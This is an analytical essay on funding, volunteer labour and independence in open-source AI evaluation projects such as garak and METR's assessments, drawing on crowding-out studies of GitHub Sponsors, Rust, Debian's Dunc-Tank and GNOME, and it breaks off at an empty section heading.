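# Paid Roles, Volunteers and Independence in Open-Source AI Safety and Evaluation

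## Open AI testing projects and the people who are paid to work on them

Open-source AI testing projects are public collections of software, test questions and methods for finding out what AI models can do and how they fail. Anyone may use them, and outsiders can, at least in principle, help write them. A project with both features is a commons project. Some of the people who build these projects hold funded roles, meaning they receive a salary, contract, grant, stipend or bounty for the work. Others are volunteers, who receive no money for it, whatever their day job. Companies and governments rely on such tests when they judge how dangerous a model is, so it matters in practice who decides what the tests cover and whether pay has anything to do with it.

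An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do or how it behaves. The LM Evaluation Harness is a library of these tests. A user picks a model and a task, such as a set of exam questions, and the software puts the questions to the model and scores the answers. Red-teaming is less scripted, with people probing a system for harmful or unintended behaviour, as members of the public did at the DEF CON security conference in 2023. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) describes a workforce of hired specialists, outsourced contractors, gig workers and volunteers. Safety tools automate some of this probing. For example, garak, a vulnerability scanner that NVIDIA and outside contributors maintain, sends hostile prompts to a language model and records which ones succeed.

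### From an issue to merged code

Many of these projects are hosted on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and handle contributions through a similar process. Suppose someone has found a new way to trick chatbots into leaking private data and wants garak to test for it.

A contribution usually starts with an issue, a public note that reports a fault or proposes an addition. The maintainers, who review changes and can accept them, have already set much of the agenda before a volunteer opens an issue or writes any code. The contribution guide for garak, for example, limits the project to security, which excludes content safety and bias. It also puts finding new weaknesses ahead of benchmarking, meaning the upkeep of a fixed, scored set of tests. A volunteer with an excellent test for racial bias would have to take it elsewhere.

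The contributor next makes a fork, a personal copy of the code, and builds the new test there without needing anyone's permission. When the test works, the contributor sends a pull request to ask the maintainers to add the change to the official version. The maintainers set the conditions for accepting it. For example, contributors to garak must write tests for their own code and sign off each change. Anyone adding a task to the LM Evaluation Harness should run it on a publicly available model and compare the score with published results.

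The next step is review, where most of the authority lies. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) explains that outside contributors typically lack write access, the technical permission to alter the official copy. A maintainer therefore has to read the change, ask for edits and decide whether to accept it. GitHub's *About code owners* explains how a project can divide this power further by naming particular people as owners of particular files. An administrator can make an owner's approval a condition of merging. Only people with write access can be owners or edit the list of owners, so outsiders have no formal say over who judges their work.

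If the maintainers merge the new test, garak's credits will permanently list the contributor, who can then leave the project. The maintainers are left to repair the test when it breaks because a model has changed, a dataset has moved or other software has been updated.

An open licence lets people use, alter and redistribute software, but as Robles and German (2026) point out in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, it gives nobody a right to submit a change or to have one reviewed. They argue that with AI coding tools, writing a change now takes much less effort than judging one, so maintainers have less reason to want outsiders' code. Of the 209 projects whose policies they analysed, several welcome bug reports and discussion but restrict code. OpenAI accepts code for Codex, its coding agent, by invitation only, and the makers of a tool called Swamp take code only from their internal team.

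GitHub, the hosting platform, has made such restrictions easy. In February 2026 it introduced settings that let a project turn off pull requests or limit them to people with write access (GitHub, 2026). Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) reports that GitHub had added a similar limit for issues by the end of June because of the volume of submissions and the shortage of reviewers' time. AI testing projects have adopted similar restrictions. For example, Inspect Evals, a shared library of evaluations, accepts pull requests only from contributors whom the maintainers have approved in advance, according to its *inspect-evals 0.22.0* package page.

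When a project stops accepting outside code, unpaid contributors have less influence over it. Previously, a user who needed a feature the maintainers did not need could write it and submit it, which at least put finished code in front of them. Now, as Robles and German observe, the user can still describe the need but cannot improve its chances by supplying the code. If a company takes code only from its own team, only people it pays can contribute. Other projects can restrict contributions without requiring that contributors be paid staff. The developers of Ghostty, a terminal program, let anyone contribute if a maintainer vouches for them, whether or not they are paid.

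### Who pays, and on what terms

Forms of payment differ a good deal in who can stop them and what the recipient owes in return. The table shows the usual terms, but individual contracts vary.

| Form | Who can end it | What it obliges the person to do |
|---|---|---|
| Employment at a sponsoring company | The employer, by dismissal or by moving the person to other work | Assigned tasks, under the employer's rules on confidentiality and publication |
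| Government contract | The agency, under the contract's terms or by not renewing | The deliverables in the contract |
| Nonprofit salary | The nonprofit, and indirectly the donors behind it | The nonprofit's programme, including anything it has promised donors |
| Grant | The funder, most often by not renewing | The project in the proposal, and reports on it; general support leaves more room |
| Prize or bounty | The organiser, by closing the scheme | A submission that meets the published rules, which may include secrecy |
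| Computing time or model access | The supplier, often at short notice | The supplier's terms of use |
| Authorship or credit | The project's leaders, up to publication | Whatever amount of work they have set as the threshold |

NVIDIA's *Leon Derczynski* page describes the head of garak as a principal research scientist at the company and a professor at ITU Copenhagen. If NVIDIA stopped supporting garak, the licence would let others continue working on the code, but they would have to find the time themselves. *Contributions, Collaborations, and Transitions* (Zhang, Stol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the programming language Rust, cites earlier work on firms that withdrew from open-source projects, for instance after a change of business strategy.

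A grant's terms matter as well as its size. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists what the nonprofit research group has received from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million of general support in October 2026, $600,000 for computing in July and $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres in March. Epoch can spend the general support on whatever it thinks most useful, while the March grant pays only for the tracker. Because all of these grants come from the same funder, the large unrestricted grant carries the same risk at renewal as the restricted ones.

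Payment in kind is easy to overlook. MATS, a charity that trains AI safety researchers, records on its *Financial Transparency* page that OpenAI gave it ChatGPT Pro and Codex access worth an estimated $120,000 in March 2026. Such a gift can be used only for the donor's own products. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers compensation to every outside organisation that assesses its models, as direct payment, credits for using the models, or both. It adds that some assessors decline and that no payment depends on the results.

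Paying some contributors may also reduce what others are willing to do for nothing, an effect that economists call crowding out.

### Four parts of independence

Independence here means being able to choose, carry out and publish work without the permission of a funder or of the company under test. It has four parts, and a person can hold any of them without the rest:

- choice of topic: who decides which risk or ability to test;
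- conduct of the work: who picks the method and controls the access it needs;
- freedom to publish: whether anyone else can delay, cut or block the results;
- security of income: whether the person still has a living if the funder objects.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has some of these and lacks others. It is funded by donations and does not accept compensation for evaluating companies' models, although the companies supply access and free usage. An AI company that dislikes a result therefore has no fees to withhold. Even without payment, METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. Contract extracts published by OpenAI similarly require assessors to submit their work for written approval before they publish it.

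METR lists its evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement. Anyone could download these models, so METR did not need private access or a company's approval. It had the same staff and donors as in its work with OpenAI, but public access to the models gave it more freedom to publish.

The practical effect of the approval step is harder to judge. Lucas Sato, of METR, listed what the organisation had redacted from its earlier GPT-5 report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said none of the redactions affected the conclusions or the tone. The account is specific and fairly reassuring, but readers have to trust it because they cannot see the passages. A right of approval could also influence what an assessor drafts in the first place, and a list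 of redactions would not show that.

An organisation funded by donations can be independent of the companies it tests and still depend heavily on a few donors. METR says on its *Why donate?* page that independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research directions, which is plausible, though the page is meant to raise money. An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support for independent assessment unpredictable and insufficient.

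The volunteer with the new garak test is in nearly the opposite position. No funder can object, and the volunteer may pick any topic, use any method and publish the fork. The volunteer does well on all four parts, but the maintainers still control the official version, which most people will run. Unpaid people may therefore have a lot of independence but little influence.

### Telling paid work from unpaid work

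Code repositories seldom record who pays whom, so researchers have to infer it. In 2014 Riehle, Riemer and colleagues, in *Paid vs. Volunteer Work in Open Source*, estimated that about half of all open-source work was paid. They counted a commit, a recorded change to the code, as paid if it fell between 9am and 5pm, Monday to Friday, in the developer's local time. For the Linux kernel from 2005 to 2011, 45% of commits by authors fell in those hours. For a sample of more than 5,000 projects from 2000 to 2007, the figure was 47% among 580 developers whose time zones the researchers identified by hand, and 55% when they estimated everyone else's time zones from their weekly work patterns. Moving the window about an hour either way made little difference. The researchers thought the estimate was conservative because many paid developers also work in the evening.

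The office-hours rule is conservative only if volunteers mostly work outside office hours, and there is evidence that they do not. In *Refactoring from 9 to 5*, Dias, Barbosa and colleagues (2020) separated employees from outsiders in five projects owned by GitHub and found that volunteers also contributed mostly between 9am and 5pm. Riehle and colleagues partly addressed this problem by reasoning that a student who codes at eleven in the morning is delaying graduation, and so in effect sponsoring the work. But then "paid" no longer implies a payer, and questions of influence depend on who the payer is. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) gives the rule some support, reporting that open-source activity across GitHub jumps on weekends and holidays while activity by company developers drops. However, volunteers could still be doing a lot of work on weekdays.

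*Towards Automatically Identifying Paid Open Source Developers* (Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2018) provides the strongest test of the rule that commits made in office hours are paid work. It examines the job histories of 391 active contributors to Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and finds that Mozilla had hired 261 of them. Paid developers made 78% of all commits but only 74% of those made in office hours, so a commit made in office hours was slightly less likely than average to be paid work. The exact numbers may not carry over to other organisations, but a rule that does worse than chance at Mozilla cannot safely label individual contributions anywhere.

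Email addresses are a better guide, but they produce errors in both directions. In the Mozilla data, 30% of hired developers had never used a Mozilla address, and about 23% of those the method labelled as hired were volunteers. In the Rust study, Zhang and colleagues treated company and organisation addresses as paid and free providers such as Gmail as unpaid, then looked up the 500 most active developers online. They found 17 who used a corporate address but described themselves as volunteers. Those 500 people made 88% of the commits, so the totals are probably sound, but the study checked the many occasional contributors much less closely.

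Estimates of paid work can depend heavily on the method used. For Linux kernel authors, an estimate based on office hours gives 45%, while a count cited by Riehle and colleagues, based on company email addresses and a hand-kept list of employers, gives at least 75%.

Surveys have a different problem, which is that some contributors are neither clearly paid nor clearly volunteers. In the *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey* (2017), 23% of about 2,000 respondents said that open-source work was among their duties, and 34% said it was no part of their job. The other 44% contributed in the course of their work although nobody required or expected it. The paid share is therefore 23% or 66%, depending on how this middle group is counted. Zhang and colleagues call the middle case "de facto" sponsorship and note that a manager may not know about it. An employer who does not know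 about the work can hardly influence it, so in that respect these contributors resemble volunteers, although they are more like staff in having time to contribute.

AI safety projects also have contributors paid through grants and bounties, and neither working hours nor email addresses reliably identify them. Claes and colleagues consider searching by hand the most reliable way to find paid contributors, and this is feasible for a project with a few dozen regular contributors.

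### What would count as a split

An insider–outsider split is a lasting difference in decision power, access or recognition that is linked to pay and that time worked or skill alone does not explain. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of company-owned projects in which volunteers faced up to 26 times as many rejections as employees and waited an average of 11 days, compared with 2 for employees. These gaps may reflect such a split, but they are not enough to establish one, because the employees may also have known the code better and worked on it all day.

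*Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems* (2026) analyzed some 50,000 pull requests that crossed from one open-source community to another and found that a prior relationship with the receiving project predicted acceptance. Outsiders had 69% of their requests accepted, compared with an estimated 83% for insiders, who already had write access. Median waiting times were almost identical for the two groups, and insiders had an advantage only after the analysis controlled for the project and the size of the change.

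To call a difference between paid and unpaid contributors a split, a researcher would need to know who was paid, from records or from the people themselves, and compare people from both groups with similar hours and track records. The difference would have to outlast a single release or funding round and concern something important, such as the right to merge code, a say over scope, access to unreleased models, or authorship.

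A change in one person's pay status would be better evidence than any comparison between different people. If a volunteer does the same work for two years and receives merge rights in the month a funder hires them, pay is the likely reason. Evidence against a split between paid and unpaid contributors would include a maintainer who loses funding but keeps contributing with the same vote, unpaid maintainers with equal authority, and paid newcomers who wait in the same queue as everyone else.

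Controlling for write access by comparing only people who have it is a sensible way to test whether reviewers favour paid colleagues, but a poor way to test whether pay matters at all, because a funded job may be how those people got write access. If a project gave write access only to staff, the comparison would include no volunteers.

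## How payment changes volunteering

When a volunteer project hires one of its volunteers, that person may do more, because the job frees up time, or may lose interest in anything outside the job. Colleagues who remain unpaid may also react, although their own pay has not changed. Writers on crowding out often discuss the reactions of paid and unpaid contributors together, but the two can go in opposite directions, and most of the research covers only the person who is paid.

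### When a person contributes

A simple condition helps to keep the two reactions apart. Take one hour of work on a project. Let E be the enjoyment it gives a person, S the standing it earns them among people whose opinion they care about, P the pay, and C the cost of the time, meaning whatever else they could have done with it. The person contributes when

E + S + P > C.

Volunteers receive no pay, so enjoyment and standing have to be enough to justify the time and effort. According to crowding-out theory, paying someone can reduce their enjoyment and standing. If the combined loss is greater than the value of the pay, the person does less.

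Enjoyment may fall because the work no longer feels freely chosen. According to the theory summarised in *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026), a reward weakens people's own interest in a task when they see the reward as control, and strengthens that interest when they see it as support. The paper cites Deci and colleagues' 1999 review of experiments, in which rewards tended to undermine interest when people expected them and had to perform to get them. A bug bounty fits that description better than a salary, though a salaried job in which a manager assigns every task could feel just as controlling.

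A developer who is offered money may also infer that the sponsor doubts their motivation, or that the work is harder and duller than it looked. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) draws on the economists Bénabou and Tirole for this point.

Payment may lower a contributor's standing, because people admire someone more for giving up their evenings to work on a shared tool than for doing the same work as a job. A paid post can also raise standing, so the overall direction is unclear.

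Whether these losses last can determine whether a volunteer stays after payment ends. As an invented example, suppose a volunteer gets 6 from enjoyment and 3 from standing, and contributes because the total outweighs the burden of the work, which is 8. A payment of 4 then cuts enjoyment to 4 and standing to 2. The total is now 10, so the person carries on, perhaps for more hours than before. If the payment stops but enjoyment and standing do not recover, the total drops to 6, and the project loses someone who used to contribute unpaid.

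In one well-known case, such an effect outlasted the money. Byfield's *Proposal to fund Debian reveals debate about developers' motivations* reports it from a blog post by Luis Villa, a contributor to the GNOME desktop software. An Israeli day-care centre began fining parents who collected their children late, and late collections went up. When the centre dropped the fines, lateness did not fall back to its old level. The parallel with paying volunteers is loose because the parents were charged rather than paid, but they do seem to have stopped treating punctuality as a courtesy.

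For unpaid colleagues, P is zero before and after the hire, so pay cannot make up for anything they lose. Their standing may fall if the hire suggests that the employee's work matters more than theirs. They may enjoy the work less if the employee takes the interesting tasks, or if they start to feel they are doing for free what someone else is paid to do.

But a hire can also make volunteering easier. A paid maintainer can review changes promptly, repair broken tests and answer newcomers' questions, so volunteers spend less time waiting and redoing work. That lowers C, and it may raise E, since most people would rather see their code used than left waiting for review. Some indirect evidence supports this. *GitHub Sponsors* (2022) cites earlier work in which projects that received donations resolved issues faster and had a short-term rise in commits. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Zhou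 and Mockus in which a newcomer's odds of becoming a long-term contributor could double if at least one issue they reported in their first month was fixed. Neither result isolates the effect of paid maintenance. Donors favour projects that are already active and popular, and newcomers whose issues get fixed may have reported better ones.

Many people join a project because they need the software to do something it cannot yet do, a reason the condition leaves out. Sonali Shah's 2006 study of two software communities found that most participants came with such a need and left once they had met it. A small group stayed, and the work became their hobby. These hobbyists took on tasks that might otherwise have gone undone, and they kept the code simple. Payment probably matters little to someone who needs one fix, but a project risks losing the hobbyists, because they stay for enjoyment and do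 much of the upkeep that a new employee would take over. Some would be glad to hand over that work, though others might lose the part they liked.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical project, 40 volunteers each give 3 hours a week, or 120 hours in all. The project then hires one person for 40 hours a week. If the volunteers keep giving the same hours, the total rises to 160. It falls below 120 only if they withdraw more than 40 hours, which is over a third of what they gave. At least 14 volunteers would have to leave for that to happen if the rest kept their hours.

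If the project hires one of its own volunteers, it gains only 37 hours, because that person was already giving 3. The total then falls if the other 39 volunteers cut their hours by about 32% or more.

The employee could spend part of the week reviewing pull requests, so that volunteers who used to wait a fortnight for an answer get one the next day. If each volunteer then gives 3.5 hours a week instead of 3, and all 40 stay, the total is 180 hours a week. The project could now lose up to 17 volunteers, instead of 13, without being worse off than at the start. Counting hours probably understates the gain, since with faster review more of each hour ends up as accepted code.

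The least realistic part of the example is that all the volunteers give the same amount of time. In Rust, 7% of developers made 80% of the commits. Suppose that four of the 40 volunteers give 20 hours each and the other 36 share the remaining 40 hours. If two of those four leave, the project loses as many hours as the hire adds, even if everyone else is happy with the hire.

The money may also run out. In the earlier example with equal volunteers, if ten of them leave when the project makes the hire, it has 130 hours a week while the grant lasts and 90 when the grant ends. A funder who checked the total only during the grant would think the hire had succeeded and miss the loss of volunteer hours.

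### Surveys and experiments on payment

Early studies disagreed about how payment affects the people who receive it. According to Omidmand and Nosratabadi, a 2005 survey of open-source developers by Lakhani and Wolf found that developers' sense of creativity in their work was the strongest driver of their effort, and that paid contributors put in more hours than unpaid ones. A 2006 study by Roberts, Hann and Slaughter followed developers in the Apache projects, a family of open-source software that includes a widely used web server. It found that pay and status raised contributions, but intrinsic motivation (doing the work for its own sake) did not. Pay also did not undermine motivation. By contrast, a 2000 paper by Gneezy and Rustichini, which did not study software, found that payment reduced volunteers' effort in the field.

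Omidmand and Nosratabadi pooled 41 studies of open-source software and similar collaborations, such as citizen science and prize contests. People who were paid or who valued money reported enjoying the work slightly more, whereas they should have enjoyed it less if money displaced enjoyment. The correlation was 0.21 across 11 samples, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Monetary rewards also correlated with effort (0.25). That correlation was stronger for people who received pay (0.34) than for people who expected or wanted money (0.17), which suggests that pay works largely by giving people time to contribute.

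This is decent evidence against the idea that paid contributors have generally stopped enjoying the work. It is much weaker evidence about how payment affects any one person, because most of the studies surveyed people only once. If companies hire the volunteers who like the work most, pay and enjoyment will be correlated even if each person enjoys the work a little less after being hired. Omidmand and Nosratabadi raise this possibility and recommend following the same contributors before and after pay begins.

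Omidmand and Nosratabadi do not accept one of their comparisons as a valid test of crowding out. Enjoyment was weakly related to effort in settings with monetary rewards (0.10) and strongly related to it in settings without them (0.51), which resembles crowding out. However, three of the four samples without rewards came from a single article, so the gap may reflect the kind of task in that article.

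An experiment avoids the problem of who gets hired because the researcher decides which terms each participant sees. Alexy and Leitner ran one in 2010 with 201 participants, and it provided one of the 11 samples used to calculate the correlation between enjoyment and money. It was a scenario experiment, so participants responded to a described situation instead of doing paid or unpaid work.

Stated reactions like these may not predict what volunteers will do. In the pooled data, altruism had a correlation of 0.53 with people's intention to keep contributing, but only 0.21 with the work they did. For money, both correlations were 0.25. Volunteers who say they will stay out of loyalty may therefore stop contributing when they get busy, and those who threaten to quit over a colleague's salary may not follow through.

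The pooled results also bear on the standing term in the condition. People who cared about their reputation put in more effort on platforms that display status publicly through points, ranks or badges (0.35), but not on platforms without such displays (0.00). Only three samples came from platforms without them. If the pattern holds, a hire that reduces the visible credit volunteers get could reduce their effort more on a site like GitHub than on a site that doesn't display status.

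### The GitHub Sponsors study

GitHub launched its Sponsors programme in May 2019 to let individuals and organisations give money to developers. A developer registers, usually sets tiers of support, and may offer something in return, such as a mention in a project's documentation or priority help with bugs. The programme has grown since the main study of it. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026) reports 49,148 registered users in March 2026, up from 14,892 in June 2022.

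Conti and colleagues first asked what happened to developers who registered, whether or not anyone then paid them. They compared the change in these developers' monthly activity after May 2019 with the change among randomly chosen active users who never registered. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed gap between the groups. Registered developers were already far more active before then, so the researchers also gave extra weight to people in each group who most resembled the other group.

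Relative to the comparison group, registered developers created 54% more repositories, the folders that hold a project's code. Their commits rose by about 50%, and the issues they opened by about 72%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch. The prospect of money therefore seems to have led developers to do more work, but the size of the effect is doubtful. Conti and colleagues did not know when each person had registered, so they treated everyone registered by June 2022 as registered from the start. Their estimate of the launch's effect would therefore include the extra work of a developer who became much more active two years later, in 2021, for some other reason, and then registered because sponsorship had become worth having.

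To measure the effect of receiving money, the paper also compared registered developers who received a first sponsorship with registered developers who never did. This comparison is fairer because everyone in it had asked for money. Sponsored developers created more repositories in the first month after the sponsorship and fewer from then on. Overall, the paper reports a 16% drop in new repositories, though its coefficient of −0.152 works out to 14%. Issues fell by about 8%.

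Commits showed no detectable change. Conti and colleagues conclude that the developers kept coding as hard as before but moved their effort away from new projects and community tasks, which they interpret as money crowding out intrinsic motivation. However, the 95% confidence interval for commits runs from a fall of about 26% to a rise of about 24%, so a substantial change in either direction could have gone undetected.

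Crowding out may explain the fall in new projects, but so may a more ordinary shift towards maintenance. Sponsors usually pay people for a tool that already exists, so a developer may try to satisfy them by maintaining that tool instead of starting another, which would be good for anyone who depends on it. The drop was clearest for repositories that nobody else had copied, at about 21%, while the estimates for the most popular repositories were too uncertain to show whether those declined. A shift towards maintenance explains the fall in issues less well, because reporting faults is part of maintaining software.

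Conti and colleagues also tested whether small sums had discouraged developers. GitHub had promised to match early participants' sponsorship income, up to $5,000, in their first year. If disappointing sums caused the decline, it should have deepened once the matching ended and incomes roughly halved. The researchers found no detectable effect. But the interval for new repositories runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 6%, and GitHub stopped taking applications for matching at the start of 2020, so many developers who joined later had no matching to lose. In the abstract, the researchers describe the decline as occurring regardless of the amount received, which is a stronger claim than this test can support.

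The sample size is uncertain too. The introduction gives 14,892 registered developers and 87,310 others, while a table of descriptive statistics gives 9,955 and 36,197. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Better Keep the Twenty Dollars* (2025), which announces a July 2025 seminar on a later version, mentions nearly 100,000 GitHub users, closer to the first pair's total. Both samples are big enough for the main results, but a reader cannot tell which one produced them.

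These findings cover only people who received money or had signed up to receive it. The study did not examine whether a developer's unpaid collaborators did more or less work after the developer gained a sponsor.

### Who stays with Rust

Zhang and colleagues found that paid Rust developers were more likely than unpaid ones to become long-term contributors. They had predicted the opposite, as might be expected if payment weakened people's attachment to a project. They counted someone as a long-term contributor if that person had stayed for at least three years and ranked in the top fifth by number of commits in at least three years. Their analysis covered 2,609 developers and controlled for how much each person had contributed in their first month, how large the changes were and what kind of work they involved.

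The coefficient for being paid was 1.55 on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.25. Raising e to the power 1.55 gives about 4.7, so a paid developer's odds of becoming a long-term contributor were about 4.7 times those of a similar volunteer (95% confidence interval roughly 2.9 to 7.7). In terms of probability, if a volunteer had a 2% chance, a similar paid developer would have a chance of about 9%.

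The association is strong, but it need not mean that pay makes people stay. Mozilla assigned more than a dozen engineers to Rust full time in its early years, and these people had both a salary and a founding role. Companies also hire people who have already shown that they will stay. Four of the 48 volunteers who answered Zhang and colleagues' survey described contributing for a long time before being paid. The definition of a long-term contributor also favours paid staff, since people who work on Rust full time can reach the top fifth by commits more easily than those who contribute in their spare time.

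Zhang and colleagues also compared 24 Rust volunteers before and after they took paid jobs. They found no significant difference in how often the volunteers contributed, how large their changes were, what kind of tasks they took on or how much they worked with others. This is evidence against either a large loss or a large gain in effort among those who were paid. With only 24 people, nearly all already core contributors, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

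### How unpaid colleagues react

Researchers know much less about how bystanders react when volunteers take paid jobs. Zhang and colleagues collected 650 online comments about Rust volunteers who had done so, and used a language model to sort them by emotion. About 13% were negative, 24% were joyful and most of the rest were neutral. Some of the complaints were more about one employer, Amazon, than about payment itself. The figures also cannot show whether annoyed commenters wrote less code.

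Comparing whole projects comes closer to measuring what colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found more volunteers in projects where companies contributed in more varied ways, and found that projects dominated by one company were less likely to last. But companies choose which projects to join, so these differences may have existed before the companies joined.

The fullest first-hand record of a bystander reaction comes from Debian, an operating system that about 1,000 volunteer developers maintained in 2006. In September that year, several prominent members set up Dunc-Tank, a fund outside the project. *Announcement of Dunc-Tank.org* describes a plan to use donations to pay Debian's two release managers, Steve Langasek and Andreas Barth, to work full time for a month each, so that the next version, nicknamed etch, could come out on 4 December. Anthony Towns, Debian's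 elected leader and a founder of the fund, explained the choice to Tay (2007) by saying that Langasek had been spending up to 18 hours a day on his ordinary job, which left him too little time to work on the faults holding up the release.

An argument about motives began on the day of the announcement. Byfield reported that the developer Lucas Nussbaum cited Villa's blog post to warn that paying volunteers can reduce participation overall. Ted Ts'o, a Linux kernel developer who supported the fund, replied that most core kernel developers had moved from volunteering to paid work without any harm that he could see. Raphaël Hertzog, another supporter, thought that an on-time release would itself encourage people tired of delays.

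By late October, 17 people had signed a statement against the scheme. In *Position Statement to the Dunc-Tanc "experiment"*, Jaspert, Schmehl and colleagues (2006) wrote that the scheme had turned Debian into a "two-class project", in which two people would earn $6,000 each and everyone else's work seemed to matter less. They reported that some members had left or cut back, that security and system administration work had shrunk, and that the project's weekly newsletter no longer came out every week. The signatories objected to Debian's own leaders becoming, in effect, the employers of two members. They did not mind companies paying people to work on Debian, as companies had done for years, because those companies were paying for things they needed themselves.

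Most developers who voted did not share the objection. A motion to remove Towns as leader failed by 277 votes to 48, according to Debian's *Results for General Resolution* (2006). In a second ballot, members could wish success to projects that funded Debian, support Towns without endorsing his outside projects, or ask for further discussion. Debian's *General Resolution* (2006) shows that the first option beat further discussion by 227 to 93 and the option that withheld endorsement by 177 to 128. Even so, a small group could do noticeable damage by cutting back, because Debian relied on some members more than others. Several of the 17 signatories helped to run the package archive, security or publicity.

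Payment seems to have had a good effect on the two recipients, though the evidence is limited. Towns told Tay that the number of faults serious enough to block the release fell from about 200 to 100 while Langasek worked full time, and to between 50 and 75 during Barth's month. Barth said he could fix a couple of faults a day, when a single one used to take him several days of spare time, although this left him little time for his other duties. Both men went back to their day jobs afterwards, and Towns said they were still working just as hard in the time they had.

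Barth is also the most useful source on how the scheme affected unpaid developers, because he had gained from it and had little reason to exaggerate its costs. Byfield's *Dunc-Tank continues to make splash* quotes him as saying that some people who used to do good work had "reduced their involvement drastically", well before he started his paid month. He rejected a press report that disgruntled developers had sabotaged the release, and blamed the delay on the usual serious faults. Byfield reported that a first payment had been made, but Towns said in January 2007 that the two men were still waiting to be paid. Either way, colleagues had begun to cut back in response to the plan before they could have seen much of its results.

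Some opponents worked harder. A group called Dunc-Bank set out to delay the release by finding as many faults as possible, which someone would then have to fix. Towns thought that this produced a better system but a later release. These volunteers had moved to a different task with a different aim, but a simple count of hours would have shown a gain.

Debian missed the December date and released etch the following April. It is impossible to say how much of the delay came from the dispute. Removing some restrictively licensed code from the kernel took until 5 January, which held up the installer. *Debian etch*, a set of slides from a talk in February 2007, lists demotivated developers and time lost in discussion among the causes, along with unrealistic planning and a premature freeze on new changes. Jaspert and colleagues had asked in their statement how anyone would compare the outcome with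 a Debian that had never tried the scheme, and no such comparison was possible.

The dispute suggests that the people who withdrew were reacting mainly to a loss of standing. They had worked alongside paid colleagues for years, so money alone does not explain their reaction. This time a few leaders had chosen two people to be paid, and the rest took the choice as a judgement on the value of their own work. Hertzog already had an idea for a permanent scheme that would have addressed part of the complaint. Any developer could propose work for funding, and either the donors or the whole membership would choose among the proposals.

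## How paid roles bring standing and decision power

Langasek and Barth were already Debian's release managers when Dunc-Tank proposed to pay them, so their authority did not come from the money. In other projects, a company assigns an employee whom nobody there knows, and any authority comes later. The fact that paid developers are in charge of a project therefore does not show whether their pay or their standing came first.

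Contributors to a project usually gain authority by first spending hours working on the code and learning it. They then join planning discussions and start reviewing other people's changes, and some eventually get the right to accept or reject those changes. Pay can help at every stage, but not always in the same way.

### From hours to merge rights

Early on, pay helps contributors mainly by giving them time. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours to learn a large codebase well enough to review changes to it. A full-time employee could do this in 25 weeks. A volunteer with five hours a week would need almost four years, by which time much of the code will have changed. A student with free summers or someone living on savings could put in the same hours as the employee without being paid.

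Time alone does not bring standing, however. In *Managing the Bazaar*, Berdou (2007) used interviews and surveys to study GNOME and KDE, two desktop environments for Linux. One case concerns developers at Wipro, an Indian software house, whom Sun Microsystems had subcontracted to work on GNOME. Their success depended on how many bugs they fixed and logged, and nobody expected them to join the community. The documentation was poor, so a dozen of them began asking questions on the public channels at the same time, which unsettled the volunteers. A GNOME developer then at Sun said that they worked very hard but that the community could hardly see what they achieved. They seem to have gained little influence from their pay or their hours.

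Pay more directly affects who is present where people make plans. An employer can cover travel and put several contributors in one office. Berdou surveyed 199 members of the GNOME Foundation, which handles the project's relations with companies. She asked about their main area of work over the previous six months and their attendance at GNOME's yearly conference from 2003 to 2005. Her sample includes 28 people who had paid jobs in open source but not on GNOME, which helps separate the effect of being a professional from the effect of being paid to work on GNOME.

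| | Volunteers (98) | Paid to work on GNOME (73) | Paid for other open-source work (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core platform | 4 | 24 | 0 |
| Main desktop | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Secondary desktop and applications | 41 | 11 | 12 |
| Development tools and releases | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Translation, documentation and similar | 35 | 11 | 10 |
| Attended none of the three conferences | 65 | 12 | 16 |
| Attended all three conferences | 5 | 23 | 3 |

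The 28 people with other open-source jobs look much like the volunteers. None of them worked mainly on the core platform, the shared libraries that the rest of GNOME depends on, whereas a third of those paid to work on GNOME did. If professional skill were enough to bring someone into the core, a few of the 28 should have been working there. The numbers are small, but they suggest that being paid to work on GNOME itself is what matters.

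Conference attendance differed just as sharply. Berdou's table shows that 23 of the 73 developers paid to work on GNOME (32%) went to all three conferences, compared with 5% of volunteers. Her text puts the paid developers' figure at close to 65%, but she got that number by adding the percentages of two separate groups. According to *Differences between paid and volunteer FOSS contributors*, a summary of her thesis, many volunteers lack the money to attend such events.

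The survey cannot show whether the job or the core work came first. Berdou's interviews suggest that the core work often did, because companies tended to recruit volunteers who were already on a "critical path" in the project. The GNOME pattern also does not hold everywhere. According to the same summary, paid developers in KDE attended more conferences and maintained more modules (separate parts of the software), but Berdou could not confirm that they were more likely to contribute to the software's critical parts.

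A maintainer can have considerable authority. When GNOME 2.10 was released, 92 people maintained its 110 modules, and about three-quarters of the modules had a single maintainer. Anyone who wanted to change one of those modules had to convince that one person. Most elected members of the GNOME and KDE boards were also employed or self-employed contributors. Candidates win votes more easily from members who have met them and use their code.

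In a community-run project, an employer cannot normally grant this authority. Other maintainers give it to a person, who can keep it after changing jobs. *Differences between paid and volunteer FOSS contributors* reports that paid developers often keep maintaining a module in their spare time after their company has moved them to other work. A company that owns its project can give write access along with the job, so in those projects pay may matter directly at the last stage too.

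### The Gstreamer meeting

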